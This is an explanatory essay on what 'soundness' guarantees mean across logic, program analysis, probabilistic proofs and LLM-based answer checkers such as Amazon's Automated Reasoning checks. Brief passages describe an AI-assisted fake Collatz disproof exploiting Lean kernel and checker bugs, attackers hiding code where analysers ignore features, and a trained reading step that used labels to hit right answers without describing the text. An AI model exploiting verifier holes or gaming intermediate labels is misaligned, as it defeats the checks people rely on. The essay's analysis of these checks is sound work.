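# Soundness as a Percentage: How to Read Measured Verification Guarantees

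## What soundness means in logic, program analysis and probabilistic proof

Soundness is a property of systems that certify things, such as proof systems, type checkers, program verifiers and cryptographic protocols. In mathematical logic, a proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. Other fields borrowed the word, each changing its meaning slightly, and it has recently appeared in product announcements. Some companies sell checkers for AI output in which a language model translates an answer into logical formulas and a solver tests the formulas against a set of rules. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks is one example. A checker's makers may report its soundness as a percentage, for instance "over 99%".

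A logician would find the phrase "soundness as a percentage" odd, since a system with one false theorem is unsound, however many of its other theorems are true. But in the theory of probabilistic proofs, soundness does carry a probability, and some program analysts call tools "more sound" or "less sound". Readers can easily take a number from one of these fields to carry the guarantee it would have in another.

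### Arguments and proof systems

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. For example, this argument about a company's leave policy is valid: everyone with a year's service gets parental leave; Maria has three years' service; therefore Maria gets parental leave. If the policy excludes contractors and Maria is a contractor, the first premise is false and she doesn't get leave. The argument is still valid, because validity doesn't depend on what the policy really contains, but it isn't sound. A logic solver can test validity, but it can't check whether the premises match the real policy.

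A proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and it is sound if the rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. For example, a small system for proving that numbers are even might have one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, "if n is even, then n + 4 is even". It proves that 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on are even, all of which is true, so it is sound. Completeness is the converse property, that every true statement in the relevant class has a proof. This system is incomplete because it never proves that 2 is even. If the rule added 2 instead of 4, the system would be both sound and complete for the even numbers. If the rule added 1, the system would still be complete, since it would prove that every even number is even, but it would also prove that 1 is even, so it would no longer be sound.

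Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A system that proves nothing is perfectly sound, and so is a checker that rejects every answer. Any soundness claim therefore needs an accompanying figure for how much the system proves.

A logical system is sound if every statement it proves is true, so one counterexample is enough to show that a system is unsound. Consider a rule that lets someone infer "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet". In a rainy town, this rule might give the right answer on 99 days out of 100. Logicians still call it unsound, because a burst pipe can also make the street wet.

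Small errors matter because proofs chain thousands of steps together, and in ordinary logic a single contradiction is enough to derive any statement. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates this in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One of Lean's string functions had two versions that disagreed. Given a request for a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire original string. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem then follows in a few lines, as would its negation. The fault lay outside Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and the bogus proof depended on an extra axiom that trusts the compiler, which Lean lists on request. Lean's developers have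 since fixed the bug.

Lean's kernel failed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False". In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the failure to a missing check in the program; the underlying theory was fine. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. The share of Lean's past verdicts that were still correct must have been very close to 100%, but that would not have excused the bug, so de Moura does not offer it as a defence.

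The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes the same attitude in a test for commercial software. Under its Ockham criteria for program analysers (NIST, 2020), a tool's makers must claim that its findings are always correct, the tool must produce findings for most of a program, and one incorrect finding disqualifies it.

### What a soundness claim depends on

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. That truth depends on the system's assumptions and on a semantics, which fixes what statements in its formal language mean. If a formal statement differs from what its author meant, even a correct proof of it does not establish the intended claim.

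Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line example of a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. The example is an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, and it states, in correct Lean, that no natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3 solve aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles because Lean accepts false statements, although no proof of it would compile. A correct proof can also prove something weaker than the advertised theorem. OpenAI recently released hundreds of mathematics papers, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have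 assumed so.

Soundness also depends on the assumptions underneath the system. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) starts from the known result that Lean's theory is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent with the existence of infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinities. Hardly anyone expects a contradiction there, but consistency is still an assumption, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

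The guarantee also depends on the software that checks the proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, which comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz episode. It does not rule out bugs in the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program, so the developers also made a version in Rust, reasoning that the same bug is unlikely to exist in both toolchains. Even this guarantee, about the strongest currently available, has conditions, but they are few and specifically named, so a sceptic knows where to look.

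Proofs with named conditions now cover ordinary software too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote them in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random or mutated inputs to try to crash it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that an automatic step turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove, for each test program, that no input up to 64 MB makes it fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow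 in the widely used library libexpat.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantee. The guarantee covers 239 test entry points and assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment. Under those assumptions, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. This is a much weaker property than computing the right answer. The guarantee does not cover files larger than those the proofs cover, or ways into the library that none of the 239 tests uses.

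Within those limits, though, the claim covers every input, which is much stronger than covering 99% of them. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible 64 MB files, a number over 150 million digits long. If someone had shown only that 99% of these files were harmless, the number of harmful ones could still be just two digits shorter. A developer can write a line of code to reject files over a size limit, but couldn't do the same for the harmful files without knowing which ones they were.

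### Sound verifiers and complete bug finders

A static analyser examines a program's code without running it. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, traces the word "soundness" from logic to compilers, where it meant that an optimisation preserves the meaning of the program, and then to bug detection, where it means the ability to detect every possible error of a certain class. This use of the word in static analysis confuses newcomers because finding every error sounds like completeness.

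Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, uses the definition from logic, by which an analysis is sound if its claim implies the truth. Soundness then depends on what one takes the output to claim, and often that claim exists only in the user's mind. If a tool prints ten warnings, the claim might be that these ten bugs are real, which treats the tool as a bug finder, or that there are no others, which treats it as a verifier.

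The two readings are connected, because a sound verifier becomes a complete bug finder, one that misses nothing, if every non-approval counts as a warning. Soundness means that any program the verifier approves has no error of the relevant kind, so a program with such an error always gets a warning. The verifier may also raise many false alarms, since soundness doesn't prevent it from rejecting correct programs. Fuzz testing, by contrast, is a sound bug finder because every crash it reports is real, but it is a very poor verifier because a week without crashes proves very little.

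Sound verifiers usually raise false alarms because no algorithm can give the right answer on every program for most interesting properties, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. A verifier that never approves a bad program and always finishes must therefore reject some good ones. In practice it over-approximates, which means that it considers a set of behaviours at least as large as the real one. Suppose a program sets y to 1 if a condition holds and to −1 otherwise, and then divides by y. A simple analyser that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each variable records that y lies between −1 and 1. That range includes zero, so the analyser warns about a division by zero that can never happen. A finer analysis would avoid this false alarm but need more computation, and it would raise others elsewhere.

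Xie and colleagues therefore weigh soundness against computation and the user's time. In their view, no one can say whether soundness is good or bad without naming the application and estimating these tradeoffs. They expected unsound tools to arrive first in almost every area, and sound tools to follow where a single missed bug could be catastrophic, such as in security-critical software.

### Tools that are unsound on purpose

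In *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015) wrote that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of (one that follows data through an entire program) made unsound choices on purpose. The typical tool had a sound core that covered all the behaviours of most language features, but it treated a few awkward features as though they did almost nothing.

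JavaScript's `eval`, which runs a string of text as code, is the clearest case. If the analyser can't work out what the string will be, a sound analysis has to assume it could be any code. Almost anything might then happen in the rest of the program, so the analysis has nothing useful to report. Tool builders therefore make the analyser treat `eval` as if it did nothing. Other cases are Java's reflection, which lets a program choose classes and methods using names it computes while running, and C's `setjmp` and `longjmp`, which jump from one part of a program to another.

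The manifesto calls a tool of this kind "soundy", meaning mostly sound, with specific and well-identified exceptions. It defends such tools on two grounds. Handling every feature soundly usually destroys precision, and with it the ability to analyse large programs. Many users, such as programmers who want auto-completion or a general bug detector, can also live with some missed behaviour. But the manifesto objects to papers that mention the exceptions only in an aside, and it asks researchers to state the gaps and measure their effect on the results. It points out that "sound except for `eval`" is of little use if nearly every program of any size calls `eval`.

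The manifesto lists security analyses among the users that can tolerate unsoundness, and this is where it is weakest. It assumes that the awkward features occur about as often as well-meaning programmers use them, and doesn't consider someone who writes code to evade the tool. That person can use a published list of ignored features to decide where to hide malicious code, such as inside an `eval` if the analyser treats `eval` as doing nothing.

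A determined search can find bugs that ordinary use would miss, as Lean's kernel bug shows. The bug was unintentional, but it was in a similarly neglected part of the system. Triggering it required using Lean's metaprogramming facilities to pass a malformed definition directly to the kernel, so honest mathematicians writing proofs in the normal way might have gone decades without meeting it. The fake disproof of Collatz exploited it, and also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, through a second, unrelated bug. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected this, arguing that soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component working correctly and that a kernel has to reject bad input from any source. He also reports that AI agents are very effective at finding such holes, so the search gets easier every year.

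In fairness to the manifesto, the gaps exist whether or not they are disclosed, and disclosure can help users avoid them. A security team that knows about the `eval` problem can refuse all code that contains `eval`, which it couldn't know to do if the gap were described only as "the remaining 1%".

### Measuring deliberate unsoundness

Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, were the first to measure systematically how much the deliberate gaps matter in ordinary code. They studied Clousot, a widely used commercial analyser for programs on Microsoft's .NET platform. They spent two years collecting its unsound assumptions by reading publications, testing the tool and questioning its designers.

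One of those assumptions is that integers have no upper limit. A standard 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that value normally wraps it round to a large negative number. Clousot will therefore approve code that breaks when the wrap-around happens. Other assumptions concern two names that refer to the same piece of memory, or methods that a programmer has labelled free of side effects.

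A program called Inspector-Clousot processed the code of six open-source C# projects and, at most points where Clousot made an assumption, inserted a statement making it explicit. The researchers then ran each project's own test suite and logged whether each assumption held. Finally, they read every method (a named unit of code, like a function) in which an assumption had failed, to see whether Clousot had missed a bug because of it.

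Of the 978 methods analysed, 326 (33%) contained no unsound assumptions. The test suites exercised assumptions in 396 of the other 652, and assumptions failed in 55 of those 396, about 14%. Across projects, this share ranged from 1.7% in a program-verification tool to 26.3% in a library of data structures. The failures occurred at 70 distinct places in the code. Christakis and colleagues found no error at any of these places that Clousot had missed.

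The reason is that a false assumption does harm only if something later depends on it. In the data-structure library, for example, many failures involved variables that the programmers fill in on first use. Clousot assumed these variables were never empty. Sometimes they were, but in some of these cases the code passed them to library functions that accept empty values.

A project can have several correct failure rates, depending on what is counted. BCrypt.Net, a password-hashing library, broke the no-overflow assumption 102,488,804 times in 326,722,626 executions, a rate of 31%. All of those failures came from four statements in one loop, where the overflow was probably intended. The rate is 36% if we count statements (4 of 11), and 8% if we count methods and include all kinds of assumption (1 of 12).

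The zero is encouraging, but the test conditions favored it. Every test in the six suites was passing, so the projects' developers had already fixed whatever errors those tests could reveal, which Christakis and colleagues say partly explains the result. Their manual reading did cover all the paths through each method, including those no test reached. The tests never exercised the assumptions in 256 of the 652 methods, and the instrumentation left out several known gaps, such as reflection and concurrency. The developers were also trying to make their code work, so the study supports the manifesto for code written in good faith but has no bearing on the objection about attackers.

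It is also a study of unsoundness that the designers chose, but tools can be unsound by accident too. In *Differentially Testing*, Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz (2019) ran six leading analysers on about 26,000 programs, compared the verdicts to expose mistakes, and found soundness or precision problems in four of them.

By then analysts had begun to talk about soundness as a quantity. Vardoulakis (2018), in *On quantifying the degree of unsoundness of static analyses*, called for mathematical descriptions of unsound tools so that practitioners could compare them exactly. Smaragdakis uses the term "empirical soundness" for measuring unsoundness and pushing it towards zero, and says that this approach makes it meaningful to call one tool "more sound" than another. It is the closest precedent for the percentages that makers of AI checkers now publish. He also describes a second approach,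 which keeps the strict meaning of soundness but gives up coverage. The analyser reports a result for a variable only when that result is certain, and otherwise leaves it blank. On realistic programs this "defensive analysis" still covered about 40% of the variables.

### Proofs in which soundness is a probability

In theoretical computer science, the definition of soundness for interactive proofs includes a number. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in the 1980s, and László Babai independently proposed a close relative. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has modest computing power and can toss coins.

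A standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind verifier. The prover claims that the balls differ in colour. The verifier holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time, but if the balls are identical, he can only guess and has a one-in-two chance of being right, whatever his strategy. The chance that a lying prover answers correctly in all of twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

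Completeness here means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim, always or with high probability. Soundness means that, whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts a false claim with at most some small probability. The soundness error is the maximum value of that probability, which is calculated over the verifier's own coin tosses.

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, gave a beautiful example in the 1970s that needs no conversation at all. Someone hands over three square grids of numbers, the matrices A, B and C, and claims that A times B equals C. Multiplying A and B again by the schoolbook method would settle it, but for grids of 1,000 by 1,000 this takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' check is much cheaper:

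1. Pick a column r of zeros and ones, tossing a fair coin for each entry.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two answers agree, and reject if they differ.

Each of the three multiplications involves a grid and a single column, so a test on the 1,000 by 1,000 grids takes about three million steps.

If C is correct, the answers always agree. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The check accepts only if D times r is zero in every row, including row i. The total for row i is the nonzero entry times r's j-th coin, plus a sum that depends only on the other coins. Once the other coins have landed, that sum is fixed. Changing the j-th coin from 0 to 1 then changes the total by the nonzero entry, so the total can be zero for at most one of the coin's two values. A fair coin lands on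 that value half the time. Any wrong C therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/2, even if it was carefully designed to fool the test.

If we run the test twenty times with fresh coin flips and accept only if all twenty runs pass, a wrong product gets through with probability at most (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. This bound holds only if the coins are fair and whoever supplies C does not know how they will land.

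For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the submitted C has rows (20, 21) and (43, 50), so one entry is 1 too high and its neighbour is 1 too low. Of the four possible columns r, this wrong product passes for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and fails for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so choosing r by coin flips catches the error with probability exactly one half.

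Suppose an engineer always uses r = (1, 1) instead of choosing r at random. The check then compares row totals. To evaluate it, the engineer runs it on 10,000 wrong products, each with an error in a single entry. Any such error changes a row total, so the check catches all 10,000. But it accepts the C above, whose two errors cancel, and repeating it doesn't help, because a deterministic check gives the same result every time on the same input.

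A soundness error and a score on test cases can both be given as numbers, but they measure very different things. The soundness error is the highest probability, over all false claims, that the checker's random choices lead it to accept the claim, whereas a test score is an average over the inputs someone collected. A deterministic checker either always accepts a particular false claim or always rejects it, so a 1% failure rate on false claims means that one in a hundred of those tested gets through every time, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

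A checker built on a language model may well give different verdicts on different runs, but this randomness alone does not restore the stronger guarantee. Without a proven bound that holds for each false input separately, there may be false inputs that the checker accepts 999 times in 1,000. Even twenty independent runs on such an input would all end in acceptance about 98% of the time.

### The four outcomes of a checker

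A checker here means any system that approves or declines to approve something, such as a statement, an answer, a program or a proof. An item is valid if it deserves approval by the relevant standard, which is a looser sense than the logician's "valid argument". Each decision then has one of four outcomes.

| | Checker approves | Checker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is valid** | Correct approval | False refusal |
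| **Item is invalid** | False approval | Correct refusal |

A checker that is sound in the logical sense never makes a false approval on any possible item, and a complete one never makes a false refusal. The soundness error of a probabilistic checker is an upper bound on the chance of a false approval for each individual invalid item. A measured soundness rate is a fraction calculated from counts of these outcomes on a set of test items.

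The more common terms, false positive and false negative, are ambiguous here. People who build bug finders count a warning as a positive, so their false positive is a correct program that the tool has flagged, which is a false refusal. People who build answer checkers tend to count an approval as a positive, so their false positive is a false approval. A buyer comparing a "2% false-positive rate" from each could be comparing nuisance warnings from one tool with soundness failures in the other.

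## Separate what is proved from what is measured

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use language models to translate English into logic, then a logic solver to reach a verdict, so the verdict depends on both parts. Mathematicians can prove that a solver's method never gives a wrong answer. Nobody has a comparable proof for the language models, so we can only judge their translations by testing them.

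*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the system step by step. Nearly all of them work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and their paper revises one that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title.

### Turning a policy into rules

The first component turns a company's written policy into a policy model, which consists of a list of variables, each with a type and an English description, and a list of logical rules about them. In An and colleagues' example, a park's admission policy sets the low-season fee at 75% of the regular fee, which becomes the rule "if `isLowSeason` is true, then `admissionFee` equals 0.75 times `baseFee`".

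The system splits the document into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. These programs decide whether a set of logical formulas, including arithmetic, can all be true together. If the output is malformed, the model gets the error message back and tries again. The system then merges the passages, combining variables that seem to mean the same thing and renaming different variables that share a name. This step relies on a numerical measure of how similar the variables are, so it can merge two that should stay separate. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

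Well-formed rules with the wrong meaning are harder to catch than malformed ones. Suppose a policy gives parental leave to employees with at least a year's service, and a chatbot tells someone with three months' service that they qualify. An and colleagues use this as an example of an answer that contradicts the policy. Read literally, though, the policy doesn't address people with less than a year's service. The answer contradicts it only if the rule means "employees get leave if *and only if* they have at least a year's service". The company probably meant that, but the language model has to choose between the two readings, and in another policy the same choice could be wrong.

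A company can have its own experts vet the policy model, but doesn't have to. An automatic check looks for contradictory rules and unused variables. Experts can also read the rules, either in SMT-LIB or in stilted English generated from fixed templates, so that no language model can introduce errors into the text they review. They can also write test questions and answers with the verdicts they expect. A mismatch means that either the policy model or the translation of the test is wrong. The solver can also generate test scenarios directly in logic. These don't need translation, so a mismatch must come from the policy model.

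An and colleagues spent several person-hours vetting a model of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy starts with a general rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions, such as denied boarding, later. The language model had turned both into unconditional rules, so for a passenger who was denied boarding, one rule granted a refund and the other refused it. The system reported this conflict, which made the error easy to find. If the language model had missed the exception altogether, there would have been no conflict, and the checker would have approved the answer "you can't have a refund" with a valid proof.

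Vetting also revealed an ambiguity in Ryanair's policy that logic can't resolve. The policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it.

### Turning an answer into a verdict

The second component runs each time a chatbot answers a question. Language models translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using only the variables in the policy model. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise `totalAdmissionFund` ≥ 50 and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`.

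Three language models separately translate each answer into logic, and a solver compares the translations. Each pair of premises and conclusion gets a confidence score, which is the share of the translations that imply "if these premises hold, so does this conclusion". A translation that contradicts the premises doesn't count, because it would imply the statement trivially. The solver checks logical equivalence, so "the fund is at least 50" and "the fund is not below 50" count as agreement. If two models translate an answer as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the two versions score 2/3 and 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so neither version moves on to the next step.

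An and colleagues print a prompt in which a score of 1.0 "indicates maximum certainty" that the translation is accurate, but by their definition the score means only that three language models agreed.

For each translation that passes, the solver takes the policy's rules, the premises and the conclusion. To find out whether the conclusion follows, it searches for a scenario in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If no such scenario exists, the conclusion follows. The system returns one of seven findings, in this order of precedence:

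| Finding | Condition |
|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limits |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The confidence score falls below the threshold |
| NoTranslations | The policy model has no variables that can express the text |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the conclusion |
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and premises |
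| Satisfiable | The conclusion can be true or false, given the rules and premises |

Only "Valid" is an approval. The test for "Impossible" comes first because a contradiction implies every statement. Otherwise, premises that contradict the rules could make a false conclusion come out as "Valid".

### The park example

The park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits in blocks of five, at $0.60 each, and each credit pays for $1 of admission. Credits can cover up to half of the "final admission", and using them caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

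A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough. There are two options to compare:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Paid with credits | – | −$15 |
| Cost of the credits | – | +$9 |
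| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Expense with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits but has 6 cents to spare with them, so the chatbot is wrong. The three translations agreed on the premises (a senior, in the low season, with $35.40) and on the conclusion (entry is not allowed). The solver found one scenario in which the conclusion is false and another in which it is true, so it returned "Satisfiable" and the answer was not approved. An and colleagues also asked two older language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the answer directly, and both approved it. Each correctly calculated the price without credits as $35.75, then assumed, without doing the sum, that credits couldn't help because they reduce the discount.

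The wrong answer came out as "Satisfiable" rather than "Invalid" because the premises leave open whether the visitor buys credits. For the same reason, the correct answer, "Yes, $35.40 is enough", would also come out as "Satisfiable" unless it mentioned the credits. The visitor wants to know whether there is *some* way to get in. The system's logic can't express this question because it has no quantifiers, the part of logic that expresses "some" and "all". An and colleagues left them out because policies rarely need complicated ones.

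The published feedback for this example also uses the variable `finalAdmissionFee` inconsistently. It equals 38.125 before tax in the scenario with credits, but 35.75 including tax in the scenario without them. This may be a mistake in preparing the figure, and the verdict is still right, but a solver cannot detect that a variable means different things in different places.

### What a "Valid" verdict guarantees

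A "Valid" verdict is guaranteed to be correct provided that the policy model is faithful to the policy, the translation is faithful to the answer, and the solver is sound.

The park policy shows how the first condition can fail unnoticed. In the published rule, "final admission" means the fee before tax. Half of $38.125 is about $19, which allows 15 credits, so the cheapest visit costs $35.34. But the park may have meant the fee with tax. Half of that is about $21, which allows 20 credits and lowers the cost to $33.14. Suppose a visitor has $34 and the chatbot answers that this isn't enough. Under the published rule, the system would return "Valid". If the park meant the fee with tax, this is a false approval, even though all three translations agree and the solver's proof is correct. The three language models all translate into the same policy model, so their agreement is no evidence that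 the policy model is right.

A false approval requires at least one of the three conditions to fail, which gives an upper limit on how often it can happen:

P(false approval) ≤ P(policy model wrong) + P(translation wrong) + P(solver wrong)

This is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. The bound holds even if the failures aren't independent. Each probability here is a share of the submitted answers, and a wrong rule counts only against answers whose verdict depends on it.

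Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy model is wrong for 6 answers in 1,000, the translation for 3 in 1,000, and the solver for 1 in a million. False approvals then make up at most 0.9001% of decisions. A perfect solver would lower this limit to 0.9%, while halving the policy model's errors would lower it to 0.6001%.

Of the three terms, only the solver's can be sound in the logician's sense. An and colleagues tested the whole chain at once instead of measuring each term separately. They ran it on test questions, using policy models that nobody had vetted, and calculated the "over 99% soundness" figure from the number of false approvals. Unless the solver made mistakes, that percentage reflects how well language models translated the policies and answers in one dataset.

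The logic still helps reviewers. A "Valid" finding lists the rules that support it, so a reviewer who doubts an approval can read a handful of rules instead of all 1,467.

### What the variables leave out

AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy model has no variable for whether a note is fake, the translation records that the student has a note and drops the word "fake", so the claim might come out as "Valid". A vote among three language models can't be relied on to prevent this, because all three must choose from the same variables.

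The premises can also be false. AWS warns that the system validates exactly the text it receives. If a user falsely claims to be a senior, the solver uses that claim as a premise. A "Valid" answer is therefore logically valid but not necessarily sound.

AWS generates a "fidelity report" to help reviewers find gaps. The report links each rule and variable to statements in the source document. It also scores the policy model for coverage and accuracy, and these scores are measurements too.

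### Rushby's ranking of hazards

People who verify safety-critical software met this problem long before chatbots. In *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, asked how much confidence an assessor should place in software that comes with a formal proof. He set aside wrong requirements, since they undermine the whole system, not only its software. Of the remaining hazards, he ranked first incorrect formalization, where the proof is right but "may not mean what we think it means". Second was incompleteness, where the analysis leaves out something important, as with the fake doctor's note. An unsound prover was "a distant third".

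Rushby based the ranking on personal experience, but he had some evidence for it. Researchers who ran automated analysis on specifications that people had written without such tools found flaws in most of them. Colleagues had also found flaws in some of Rushby's own specifications, though no flaw invalidated a theorem he had claimed.

He also suggested an error budget. An assessor might assign a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to errors in the formal statements, a similar figure to incompleteness, and 1 in 100,000 or less to an unsound prover. By the union bound, the total probability of a failure is at most about 2 in 10,000. These figures are an assessor's degrees of belief about a small safety monitor whose developers have tried hard to find errors in their own formal statements. A refund policy that a language model has formalized and nobody has vetted deserves much less confidence.

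### How well do translations hold up?

Three papers from 2026 are relevant to Rushby's first hazard. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates engineering requirements into linear temporal logic, which expresses what must happen always, eventually or next. An automatic filter then rejects formulas that are malformed, contradictory or true in every possible case.

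On test requirements, 86.2% of the formulas passed these checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference translation, so about two in three of the formulas that passed were wrong. Quansah and Bonnah report that the filter caught 28.4% of all errors, but their overall pass rate implies a lower figure, about 19%. They read 100 of the errors that got through, and the most common kind was wrong grouping, such as "(p until q) implies r" in place of "p until (q implies r)". Both formulas make sense, so a consistency check can't show which one the engineer meant.

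The error rate is weak evidence about current systems. The translator was a small model with 3 billion parameters, and the general-purpose models it was compared with, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Automated Reasoning checks also have a better filter, since three translators may well group the same sentence differently. But a stronger model would not change what a consistency check can detect.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, try to extend proof to the translation from English into logic. Their system derives the logical readings that a hand-built grammar allows for the English sentence, rather than asking another language model whether the translation is right. "Every student read a book", for example, has one reading in which they all read the same book and another in which they may have read different ones. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to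 any of the readings, and if it is, the system certifies the formula. The system rejects a formula only after a complete search of the readings it can handle, and otherwise abstains.

The certificate rests on Clark and Katz's stated assumption that every reading the system derives is an acceptable interpretation of the sentence. Their results show where this assumption fails. On 3,000 language-model translations of deliberately difficult sentences, the system agreed with the reference labels 99.7% of the time, and all ten disagreements were false approvals. Five involved sentences that really are ambiguous. In the other five, the system accepted a reading that the grammar allows but people would not normally intend. A similar error in a company policy would be to read "some contractors are not covered" as meaning that no contractors are covered. Clark and Katz point out that accuracy rises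 to 100% if all ten count as ambiguity, but a contractor who has cover could still be told otherwise.

Requiring these certificates reduces coverage. Clark and Katz also had the system answer a reasoning problem only if every sentence in it had a certificate. Every answer was correct, but the system answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the problems in three benchmarks. These benchmarks use simple, regular English. The system handles only a controlled fragment of the language, so it would probably abstain on much of a real refund policy.

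Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, clearly separates proof from measurement. In one experiment, a language model reads sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and a small trained network chains them together to work out whether one person is another's ancestor. Mohsenvand trained 23 networks that learned the task, and proved that each gives the right answer for any number of statements, as long as nobody is their own ancestor and the network's inputs are correct. Whether the language model reads the sentences correctly "remains a measurement". It read 24,190 of 24,192 sentences correctly, but every sentence followed one of eight fixed wordings.

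Extracting relations from text was much harder on CLUTRR, a benchmark of family stories written by crowdworkers. A network of the same kind answered 1,039 of 1,048 questions correctly when it received the family relations directly, but only 34.6% when it received the relations that the language model extracted from the text. The language model identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but a long story has ten of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 30%. The language model also reported relations for 31% of the pairs that the story did not relate.

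Mohsenvand then raised accuracy to 56.5% by taking the language model's confidence into account, and to 64.6% by training the reading step on the final answers. But this training lowered the share of relations that the reading step named correctly, from 88.6% to below 80%. It had started to use some relation names in ways that led to the right answers but didn't describe the story. A good score for a whole system therefore doesn't show that the labels in its intermediate logic have their usual meanings, and a reviewer who wants to use that logic as evidence has to check it separately.

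### Bugs in solvers and proof checkers

The solver's term in the bound is small but not zero. *CAST Continuous Fuzzing for SMT Solvers* (2026) describes a service that continuously tests two leading SMT solvers, Z3 and cvc5, on automatically generated formulas. In 90 days it found 42 bugs, 12 of which affected soundness. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, reports an earlier campaign that found 483 soundness bugs in five years. Developers fixed 349 of them.

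These counts are not failure rates, because testers generate strange formulas to break solvers, whereas refund rules consist mostly of simple conditions and comparisons. Someone who wants a false approval also can't send formulas directly to the solver. They would have to get them past the translators, and misleading the translators would be easier. A second solver offers further protection with little extra work, since An and colleagues' "Valid" findings include enough information for an independent prover to check them.

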